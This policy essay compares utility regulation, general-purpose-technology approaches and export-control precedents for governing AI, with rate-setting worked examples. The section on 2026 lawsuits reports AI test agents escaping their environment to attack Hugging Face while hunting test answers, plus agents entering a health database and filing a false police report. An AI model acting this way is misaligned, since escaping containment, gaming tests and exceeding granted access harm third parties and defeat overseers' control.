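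*First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026), El-Sayed's campaign plan, proposes a weaker version. It would require Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta to sell any controlling interest in a frontier AI company. Google would lose its own AI laboratory. But the plan's examples of the problem include Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI, which are minority holdings that a rule about control might not affect.

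### Chips, cloud computing or models

Sitaraman says that courts and legislatures never had a checklist for utilities and identified them by overlapping similarities. Utilities tend to be services that other businesses need as inputs, and factors such as high fixed costs or the difficulty of switching supplier usually weaken competition between providers.

Chips are the most concentrated layer. Narechania and Sitaraman cite 2023 estimates that Nvidia had 80% to 95% of the market for graphics processors used in AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for chips with the smallest features. But a chip is a good, which the buyer can keep for years or resell, and an American commission has little authority over a factory in Taiwan. For chips, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a duty to treat customers equally, at least while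 supply is scarce.

Cloud computing fits the utility model much better. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control nearly two-thirds of the world market, according to Nie and colleagues, and a single large data centre can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Customers rent computing by the hour, so a regulator can measure what they bought. Nie and colleagues would start with the state utility commissions. These commissions already set utilities' prices, approve infrastructure upgrades and make operating rules, as CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators* explains.

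Computing services can move work from Ohio to Oregon in seconds, so a federal commission would make more sense as a regulator than a state one. Nie and colleagues also make computing sound more uniform than it is. A single rented server is a fairly standard product, but a laboratory training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips wired together, often to its own design.

The case for treating AI models as a utility is mixed. Thousands of businesses use them as an input, and remote access to them is plainly a service, but customers can often switch quickly to a rival's model. The executives who protested when two Anthropic models went offline in June 2026 evidently thought that some customers had no good substitute, although Anthropic's comparison with other models suggested otherwise.

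Cohen argues in *Public Utility for What?* that the very large datasets behind AI models are quickly becoming infrastructure. Treating these datasets as a utility has a practical appeal, because a new laboratory might be able to rent chips but could not easily recreate data that its rivals have spent years collecting.

### Working out a laboratory's prices

Regulators usually begin with the total revenue that a utility needs:

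**Allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + (asset base × allowed return)**

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its working life. The asset base is the investment that customers have not yet paid back, and the allowed return pays lenders and shareholders for supplying it. The regulator then divides the total among customers, usually by their expected use.

Suppose a laboratory buys $30 billion of chips and has no other equipment. It spends $8 billion a year on staff, electricity and other running costs, and pays $1 billion in tax. The regulator allows a 10% return. Laboratories charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and this one's customers use six quadrillion tokens a year. The columns below differ only in how long the regulator expects the chips to last.

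| First year | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Depreciation | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| Taxes | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Return (10% of $30 billion) | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| **Allowed revenue** | **$18 billion** | **$22 billion** |
| Price per million tokens | $3.00 | $3.67 |

The shorter life raises the price by 22%, even though the laboratory has bought the same chips and provides the same service. A power company avoids most of this problem because its equipment can last for decades.

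A wrong guess about how long the chips will last would cost more. Suppose the regulator assumes five years, but better chips make the old ones useless after three. By then customers have paid back $18 billion, and $12 billion is still outstanding when the laboratory spends another $30 billion on replacements. If customers must pay for both sets, allowed revenue in the fourth year rises to $25.2 billion, or $4.20 per million tokens. If the regulator removes the useless chips from the asset base, as utility regulators sometimes do, the shareholders lose $12 billion.

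Shareholders who face such losses will want more than 10%. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court said that a utility's return should match the returns of businesses with similar risks. Few businesses are as risky as a frontier laboratory. A 15% return would add $1.5 billion to the first year's bill in either column.

The regulator would also have to classify the cost of training. If it counts a $2 billion training run as an operating cost, that year's customers pay for all of it. If it counts the trained model as an asset, later customers share the cost, but they may still be paying for the model after it is no longer in use.

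### Why the formula rewards buying chips

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described a flaw in this kind of regulation. A utility recovers its running costs and earns a return on its capital, K. If the regulator allows a rate of return *s* and investors require *r*, the shareholders receive an excess profit of (*s* − *r*) × K. When *s* is higher than *r*, the utility can increase that profit only by increasing K.

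Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's investors would accept an 8% return. At an allowed return of 10%, its $30 billion of chips earns shareholders $600 million more than they require in the first year. If the laboratory needs more capacity, it could buy another $1 billion of chips, which would add $300 million to customers' bills in the first year ($200 million of depreciation and $100 million of return). Or it could pay engineers $200 million to get the same additional capacity from its existing chips. Paying the engineers would be cheaper for customers, but buying the chips would earn shareholders another $20 million above the return they require.

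Economists who tested the theory on American power companies in the 1970s got mixed results. Regulators can refuse to count wasteful purchases, and the effect disappears if the allowed return is no higher than the one investors require. The effect also depends on customers who can't switch to a competitor, because an AI laboratory with strong rivals may be unable to charge the approved price.

Even so, the effect should worry people who support utility regulation for safety reasons. El-Sayed wants a pause on frontier research, but under this formula a laboratory would earn the most by building the largest cluster its regulator would approve. The regulator's approval might then become the main protection. As El-Sayed's plan points out, utility commissions can veto major decisions, so a commission could refuse a new cluster because of what the laboratory meant to train on it. But it would need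 a clear mandate from Congress, since commissions normally ask whether customers need an investment and whether the price is reasonable.

Price caps are the usual alternative. The regulator fixes a maximum price for several years and lets the company keep whatever it saves, as Britain did with its newly privatised telephone company in 1984. This removes most of the reward for buying too many chips, but it also rewards cutting costs of every kind, including the salaries of people who test models for dangerous abilities.

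### Customers a laboratory would rather refuse

AI laboratories often refuse service. They block questions about making nerve agents, close the accounts of suspected criminals, and sometimes withhold a model from the public. A utility's duty to serve everyone seems to threaten their ability to make these refusals.

Supporters reply that the duty has never been absolute. Narechania and Sitaraman write that most platforms had to accept all comers "with limited exceptions". An electricity company can disconnect a building with dangerous wiring, and a federal statute lets airlines refuse passengers or cargo that they decide might be "inimical to safety".

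These examples mostly concern danger to the service or its users. AI laboratories usually worry that a customer will get a good answer and use it to hurt somebody else. Utilities have much less freedom to act on that worry. A telephone company can't listen to calls and disconnect people whose plans alarm it. It relies on the authorities to decide who is dangerous. For example, a 1961 federal law requires it to cut off a line used for illegal interstate betting, but only after a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing.

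How much this matters depends on what the laboratory refuses. A rule against helping anyone make a nerve agent applies equally to all customers, so a regulator could approve it as part of the terms of service. A utility only has to provide the service it offers, and answering chemistry questions except those about weapons is a reasonable service to offer.

Refusing particular people is harder to defend. A laboratory may suspect an account because of its location, its payment method and a pattern of odd questions, but be unable to prove anything. A regulator could let it suspend the account immediately and hear the customer's complaint afterwards. This would keep most of the protection against misuse, but the laboratory might have to explain its detection methods to someone trying to evade them.

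Limited releases, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, would cause the biggest argument. A small security company denied access could call this favouritism if its larger competitors had a far better tool. Anthropic could answer that it had no duty to serve the public because it had never offered the model to the public. A regulator that rejected this answer would probably still have to let Anthropic set conditions for access, such as proof that the applicant defends important systems, as long as the same conditions applied to everyone.

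Supporters of utility regulation also disagree with laboratories about which refusals of service are abuses. Nie and colleagues object to Amazon's decision to stop hosting Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Amazon said Parler could not effectively remove posts encouraging violence. Nie and colleagues think private companies should not make such decisions alone.

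OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. An antimonopoly lawyer would see this as similar to a railroad refusing to carry a competitor's coal, while an official worried about Chinese laboratories copying American models would see it as a security measure.

The safety exception therefore answers the objection that utilities would have to help poisoners, but the laboratory would still lose its present freedom to decide for itself who is too dangerous to serve. Whether that is a bad thing depends on whose judgement one trusts more, the laboratory's or a commission's, and commissioners are often political appointees.

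### Rivals, open weights and the pace of change

The simplest objection to treating AI as a utility is that AI companies already compete hard. Sitaraman notes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat American models with a fraction of their resources. If a small foreign firm can do that, the AI industry seems more competitive than Chicago's grain elevators were.

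DeepSeek also publishes its weights. Narechania and Sitaraman are sceptical that open models will solve the problem, because the people who use them still need chips and cloud computing. They note that Amazon built its own database service to compete with MongoDB, an open-source product, and that Linux, a free operating system, never seriously challenged Windows or Apple's iOS. But Linux dominates cloud servers, so it is a poor example for their argument.

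The argument about dependence is much better, but it supports regulating cloud providers rather than models. If anyone can download a good model, no laboratory controls an input that everyone needs, though the companies that rent out the computers to run it still might.

Another objection is that utility regulation is slow. When El-Sayed proposed it for AI, a spokesperson for Mallory McMorrow, one of his rivals for the Democratic nomination, called Michigan's version "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive". Regulators commonly take most of a year to decide an electricity price. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 about two months after Mythos Preview, so at that pace a regulator would often be setting the price of a model that its developer had already replaced.

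Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's structure stays the same even though its products change quickly, and that waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves. Developments since 2024 support them on cloud computing, where the same three companies still lead. Rules on equal treatment and separation can also still apply when models change, unlike a set price per token.

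Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, agree that Congress should have regulated the markets AI depends on long ago. But they warn against governing new technologies with laws written for other industries, and want a new expert agency. Their warning is a good reason for Congress to write a utility statute for cloud computing instead of leaving courts to extend railroad law to it.

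Opponents also say that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. *National Security Case for AI* (2024), a Vanderbilt policy paper, argues that utility-style rules would help the United States by encouraging competition and preventing abuses of power. The argument is plausible for equal access to computing, which helps new laboratories, but less so for price limits on models, because laboratories need high profits, or investors who expect them, to pay for the next round of training.

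### Free speech

A duty to carry other people's messages can conflict with the First Amendment. Several states have tried to classify Google search or social media sites as common carriers. Nie and colleagues explain that these efforts met legal obstacles because the services tailor their content to each user, whereas a common carrier is supposed to carry messages regardless of what they say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company engages in protected expression when it chooses and arranges posts for its main feeds.

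A chatbot is even less like a telephone line, because it writes the answer itself. A laboratory forced to let its model produce racist propaganda would argue that the government was compelling it to speak, but it might lose. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech at that early stage of the case.

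Price rules, published tariffs and a ban on owning a cloud company would raise fewer of these problems because they don't dictate what a model says. A cloud company that rents out processors would also have a much weaker speech claim than a laboratory that has spent months training how its model answers.

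## The case for treating AI as a general-purpose technology

People who call AI a general-purpose technology want lawmakers to regulate what people do with it and mostly leave the technology itself alone, as they do with electricity. An electricity company is a utility, but utility law has little to do with what its customers plug in. Different agencies regulate dialysis machines, lifts and lawnmowers, though all three can run on electric motors.

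### What economists mean by the term

In a 1995 paper, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg identified three features of a general-purpose technology: it spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps getting better or cheaper, and it makes further invention easier in the sectors that use it. The last feature rules out products that are merely common, such as paper clips, which don't lead to further invention.

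Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. Owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The bigger gains came once each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the floor around the work. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic, 2005) dates American electrification from 1894 to 1930 and the era of information technology from 1971. Productivity growth tended to be lower in both eras than at other times, and it slowed at the start of each.

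Weak productivity figures in AI's early years therefore wouldn't show that the comparison with electricity is wrong. But this also makes the general-purpose label hard to test until long after lawmakers have to decide. Most people who apply the label to AI base their case on the range of tasks models can already do.

The EU AI Act's term "general-purpose AI model" differs in meaning from "general-purpose technology." The Act classifies models individually, and a model can qualify before anyone has used it. A program that only designs drugs could help transform the pharmaceutical industry without meeting the EU definition. The EU category also carries duties of the kind that many Americans who call AI "general-purpose" are trying to avoid.

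### No single use to license

Licensing works best when officials know what a product is for. Wang and colleagues explain that AI built for one task has this advantage. An evaluator can test a program that predicts loan defaults by running it on past borrowers whose records the developer kept out of training, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and the scores are often a poor guide to its performance in a particular job. An agency that licensed such a model would be approving thousands of uses without good evidence about most of them.

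A regulator that oversees a single use of AI can ask better questions. If a company sells a model to read X-rays, the Food and Drug Administration can ask how often the model misses a tumour. If a bank uses the same model to reject loan applications, credit law still requires it to give applicants its reasons. Where no specialist regulator is in charge, injured people can sue for negligence, and consumer-protection agencies can pursue companies that mislead their customers. These rules don't depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, so they don't go out of date when developers learn to train one with less.

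Strict controls on AI would also do more economic harm than strict controls on a narrower technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Governments could heavily restrict nuclear technology without affecting most of the economy, but similar restrictions on AI would affect nearly every industry.

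The Institute for Law & AI's primer *Mapping AI Policy* advises policymakers to identify the harm precisely and then find whoever is best placed to prevent it. This is often, but not always, the business using the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes the argument that some harmful outputs are easiest to deal with while the developer is building the model. If a model readily explains how to make a nerve agent, its developer can fix the problem, but the thousands of businesses that have built products on the model probably can't.

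In the United States, a finding that AI is a general-purpose technology does not give any agency new powers or any company an exemption. The ordinary law of each field continues to apply unless Congress or a state passes a law specific to AI.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules about uses of AI can be more burdensome than rules about models, and gives the EU AI Act and several state bills as examples. Under rules about uses, businesses have to pay for compliance if they adopt AI, so some may not adopt it.

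### National power through adoption

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a strategic reason to care about adoption. He argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies most widely through their economies. A common alternative explanation is that they dominated the most advanced new industries. In Ding's account, spreading a technology this widely takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

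In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by using machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where more businesses learned to use computers well.

If Ding is right, a country gains less from having the best model for six months than from having hospitals and factories that can use a good one well. Controls that cut off domestic users would therefore be especially harmful, as when the June 2026 export order led Anthropic to switch off two models for Americans too. But Ding's theory is compatible with narrower controls, since a country could encourage AI use at home while refusing to sell AI to a rival.

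Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample, and none of them involved a technology that could carry out part of its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo, but an AI agent can rewrite some of the old software that stops a company from using AI.

### "AI as normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite Ding and make a similar argument about speed. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages, each with its own speed limits. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the models improve quickly.

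Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) clarifies that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They object mainly to treating AI as a separate species that may escape human control. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic new policies, and that governments should learn more about the risks and build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

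In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted much of their economics but not their view of the risks. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. They regard export controls on chips as modest and say that voluntary testing before release could usefully give defenders more time. They object much more to requiring companies to get permission to release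 each model.

Proponents argue on practical grounds that restricting a model delays access to its capabilities by only a few months, because open-weight models soon catch up. They would rather pay experts to find flaws in the networks of hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These defences would work against attackers using any model, or none.

They also compare AI to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to find its flaws. Fuzzers have been better than people at parts of this work for years, yet anyone can download them, and they have mostly helped defenders. But a fuzzer only finds flaws. It can't then take over a company network by itself, as two OpenAI models did in British tests in December 2026.

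Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that building resilience is politically difficult because it requires Congress to spend money and many agencies to cooperate, which the federal government does badly. A president, by contrast, can restrict AI companies by signing an order.

Their position has since become more conditional. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly starts improving very fast. In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

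In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and still expect human institutions to set the pace of change. In November they announced a research organisation that will look for early signs of whether that forecast holds. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. Continued testing matters for the law because their case against drastic intervention depends partly on the forecast.

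### What ordinary law reached in 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 showed that ordinary law can be applied quite aggressively. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and the ban does not mention AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

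In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC was investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer-protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could lead it to change how it designs its models.

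The FTC's power has limits. A first violation usually leads to an order about future conduct, with large penalties only if the company breaks it. The ban on deception can also discourage safety commitments, because a laboratory that publishes detailed promises gives the FTC more to enforce than one that promises nothing.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, in Tech Policy Press, describes allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has strong protections for younger users. These are fairly traditional consumer cases, in which a company sold a product that allegedly hurt its users.

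California's November 16 suit is more unusual because the models involved were not on sale. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. It alleges that OpenAI was testing experimental models without the safeguards it puts on public ones. Hundreds of AI agents got out of the test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

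Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

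California is relying on two broad and fairly old parts of its law, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled people by promising secure and closely watched testing. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, such as a blocked road or a polluted river, and a judge can order whoever is responsible to end it. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) said that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

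The possible penalty is very hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, and a million misled users would bring the total to $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company more than either penalty.

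Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sought much more under the same unfair-competition statute. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems. They also want to stop AI from conducting or directing research into such systems on its own.

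*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes a lawsuit arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including computers. Much of the groups' evidence comes from the companies. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also lists incidents in which AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

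The nonprofits must first show that they can sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement.

The remedy is a bigger problem. California judges can decline to apply this statute when a case would require them to set complex economic policy. To grant the ban, a judge would have to define "more capable" and then supervise research at five companies. The incidents in the complaint support an order to test models more safely much better than they support an order to stop making them. No agency has asked for anything so drastic, and the groups are asking for it under a general business statute.

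Ordinary law also puts conflicting pressures on the companies. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit filed in September, in which plaintiffs claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers by doing so. Within two months, plaintiffs had sued the same four companies both for slowing down together and for refusing to stop. A judge who hears only one of the cases can't resolve this conflict, but Congress could, by exempting some cooperation on safety from antitrust law.

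### Harm before anyone uses the product

The main objection to regulating uses is that some dangers arise before there is a use to regulate. A laboratory could lose control of a model during training, or use it internally for months before customers see it. The attack on Hugging Face involved no hospital, bank or employer, so none of their regulators was responsible for preventing it. Even the EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

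Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company that develops AI, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. A company would be covered if, for example, it spent more than a set amount on AI research each year. Regulators could then examine matters that have little to do with any one model, such as whether the company watches for employees sabotaging its safety systems. A spending test would also be less likely to become outdated than a compute threshold. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the proposed threshold of 10^26 operations.

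Lawsuits can deter careless experiments only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a laboratory worth $1.5 trillion expects to earn $10 billion from an experiment that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $30 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $30 billion, so the experiment is a bad idea for society. But the laboratory can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so its expected liability is only $1.5 billion, and the experiment looks profitable to the laboratory.

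Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The usual remedy is to require companies to buy insurance, but the nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's share prospectus as warning that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

*Radical Optionality* also argues that governments can't wait until very powerful AI exists to start building the institutions that could govern it, because building them takes years. This counts against relying on courts until something goes badly wrong.

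Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that resilience protects against attacks from any source. A hospital that has repaired its network is safer from both an escaped AI agent and a criminal who subscribes to an AI service. But the hospital has to pay for that protection. California objects to this in its complaint, arguing that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Resilience is a fairer answer when a customer misuses a model, because the developer is then not the main wrongdoer.

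The test for extraordinary intervention in "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't rule out regulating what happens inside a laboratory. A law requiring secure test environments would apply to the companies running the experiments and respond to a kind of harm that has already happened, and Congress could pass it in the normal way. Normal technologies have such laws too. Safety inspectors, for example, can visit a chemical plant before it has sold anything.

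Narayanan and Kapoor say that people on both sides of the debate support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They complain that the federal government has done little on any of them. Some states now require frontier developers to disclose more about safety. The harder disagreement is over recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues want early warning of it, but outside researchers mostly test models that companies have already released, and the first signs would probably appear inside a laboratory.

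## What changed when encryption, satellites and broadband were reclassified

The United States has moved other technologies between legal categories, which provides some evidence of how much a category matters. It removed encryption software from the Munitions List in 1996, added communications satellites in 1999, and removed most of them in 2014. Broadband internet became a common-carrier service in 2015 and lost that status in 2018. A 2024 order would have restored it but never took effect.

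### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Until the end of 1996, strong encryption products were on the Munitions List, and American companies needed an arms-export licence to sell them abroad. They could fairly easily export mass-market software with weaker 40-bit keys, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message encrypted with Netscape's 40-bit version.

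On November 15, 1996, President Clinton ordered the transfer of encryption items from the U.S. Munitions List to Commerce Department control. The department carried out the order on December 30 through an interim rule from its Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Encryption built specifically for military use stayed on the Munitions List.

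The rule that reclassified encryption also added controls that other dual-use items did not face. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. Software that anyone can download is normally outside the EAR, but Commerce made an exception for encryption. A programmer could mail a printed book of source code to Germany without a licence but needed one to post the same code online.

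The new 56-bit limit on key length was soon out of date. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

Commerce greatly relaxed the controls on January 14, 2000, more than three years after the transfer. It let companies export encryption of any key length to private customers after a single technical review, except in seven countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. Foreign governments could buy retail encryption products too. Anyone publishing source code only had to tell Commerce where to find it.

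Encryption was a dual-use item before and after that change, so the category alone can't explain the change. The 1996 transfer helped, because Commerce could loosen its own rules without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required to take an item off the Munitions List. But foreign competition, industry lobbying and court rulings that code can be protected speech probably mattered more.

Nobody has a good measure of the harm the controls did. A National Research Council committee estimated in 1996 that American companies were losing at least a few hundred million dollars of sales a year. Some of the damage came much later, because programmers had built weak "export-grade" encryption into web software to satisfy the old rules, and many websites still supported it in 2015. Researchers showed that year that an attacker could make browsers, including those in the United States, use the weak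 encryption.

Model weights resemble encryption code because people can copy them perfectly and licensing cannot recall them once they are public, but large models take far more hardware to make and run. A competent foreign programmer in the 1990s could use published papers to write encryption that was as strong as any American product and ran on a home computer. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Just storing these at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips.

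Foreign AI models are also weaker substitutes for American ones than foreign encryption products were. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. They also report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival laboratory, whereas export rules could do little to stop a programmer from writing encryption software with the help of a textbook. The encryption precedent is a much better guide to what happens after someone publishes a model than to whether a government can delay its training.

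### Satellites

The State Department controlled commercial satellites as defense articles for most of the two decades after 1976, until the Clinton administration transferred control to the Commerce Department in 1996. Investigators later alleged that the American manufacturers Hughes and Loral had helped Chinese engineers work out why rockets carrying the companies' satellites had failed. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) explains that the alleged violations mostly concerned information about the rockets, which the satellite licences did not cover. Some members of Congress nevertheless blamed the looser satellite rules.

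Congress put communications satellites back on the Munitions List in the annual defence bill, which Clinton signed on October 17, 1998. The change took effect on March 15, 1999. The State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) also listed scientific and research satellites.

The new duties were heaviest when a company wanted to launch from a country that was neither in NATO nor on a short list of other allies. The Defense Department had to approve a plan for protecting the technology, and the National Security Agency had to approve one for protecting encryption. The company had to notify the Defense Department before every meeting with its foreign partners and pay for the department's monitors. It even needed a licence to send technical data to an insurer, and most space insurers were in London.

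In May 2011 the State and Defense departments told Congress that commercial communications satellites could leave the U.S. Munitions List under certain conditions without threatening national security, according to Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). The departments could not remove the satellites without Congress, because a 1998 law required the listing. Congress repealed that requirement in January 2013. Most of the affected satellites moved to Commerce control on November 10, 2014, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014).

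Commerce could then treat a sale to Canada differently from a sale to a riskier country, but it did not relax the rules for China. A European satellite with even one of the transferred American parts still needed a licence to be sent to China, and the bureau said it would refuse any licence that the State Department would have refused.

American manufacturers lost ground soon after the 1999 change. Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* puts their share of commercial communications satellite orders at about 80% in the late 1990s and about 50% in 2000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) cites the bureau's 2007 study, which measured their share by revenue and found that it fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05.

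Estimates of lost sales vary much more. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, in The Space Review, combined losses in China with contracts elsewhere that American companies had avoided. For its 2014 assessment, the bureau asked companies to pick a dollar range for their losses, then added up the ranges. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, gave the highest figure, in Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*.

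| Estimate | Period | Lost sales | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | 1999 to about 2005 | $2.5–6.0 billion | $0.4–0.9 billion |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007 study | 2003–2006 | $2.35 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014 assessment | 2009–2012 | $1.0–2.0 billion | $0.25–0.5 billion |
| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | $21 billion | $1.9 billion |

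The State Department had classed its 1999 rule as "minor", a label generally meant for rules that affect the economy by less than $100 million a year. Even the lowest estimate in the table is more than twice that.

Hoffner doubts that the arms rules caused most of the decline. The telecoms industry crashed in the early 2000s, and several American satellite companies went bankrupt. European governments also had their own reasons to build a space industry. Revenue figures lag orders, because companies record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch. The high American share in 1996–98 therefore partly reflects satellites ordered earlier, under the arms rules. By 2013, with those rules still in force, the American share had reached 69%.

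The lag weakens the evidence from revenue but not from the count of orders, which fell within about a year of the change. A recession explains a drop in total orders better than it explains a drop in the American share. The recovery to 69% is good evidence that the arms rules did not cripple the industry, although the figure probably includes satellites that the American government bought at home. The rules probably cost American companies a few hundred million dollars of sales a year and account for only part of the lost market share. About half of the Space Review's estimate is business lost in China, which Congress meant to restrict and the 2014 move did not bring back.

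The survey also found companies avoiding sales that the rules may have allowed. A Canadian satellite maker wanted to buy magnets from one large company and said they were not controlled, but the company found the rules "hard to decipher at times" and refused. Among organisations that used the export system, 28% of universities had changed their research spending because of the controls, compared with 9% of companies.

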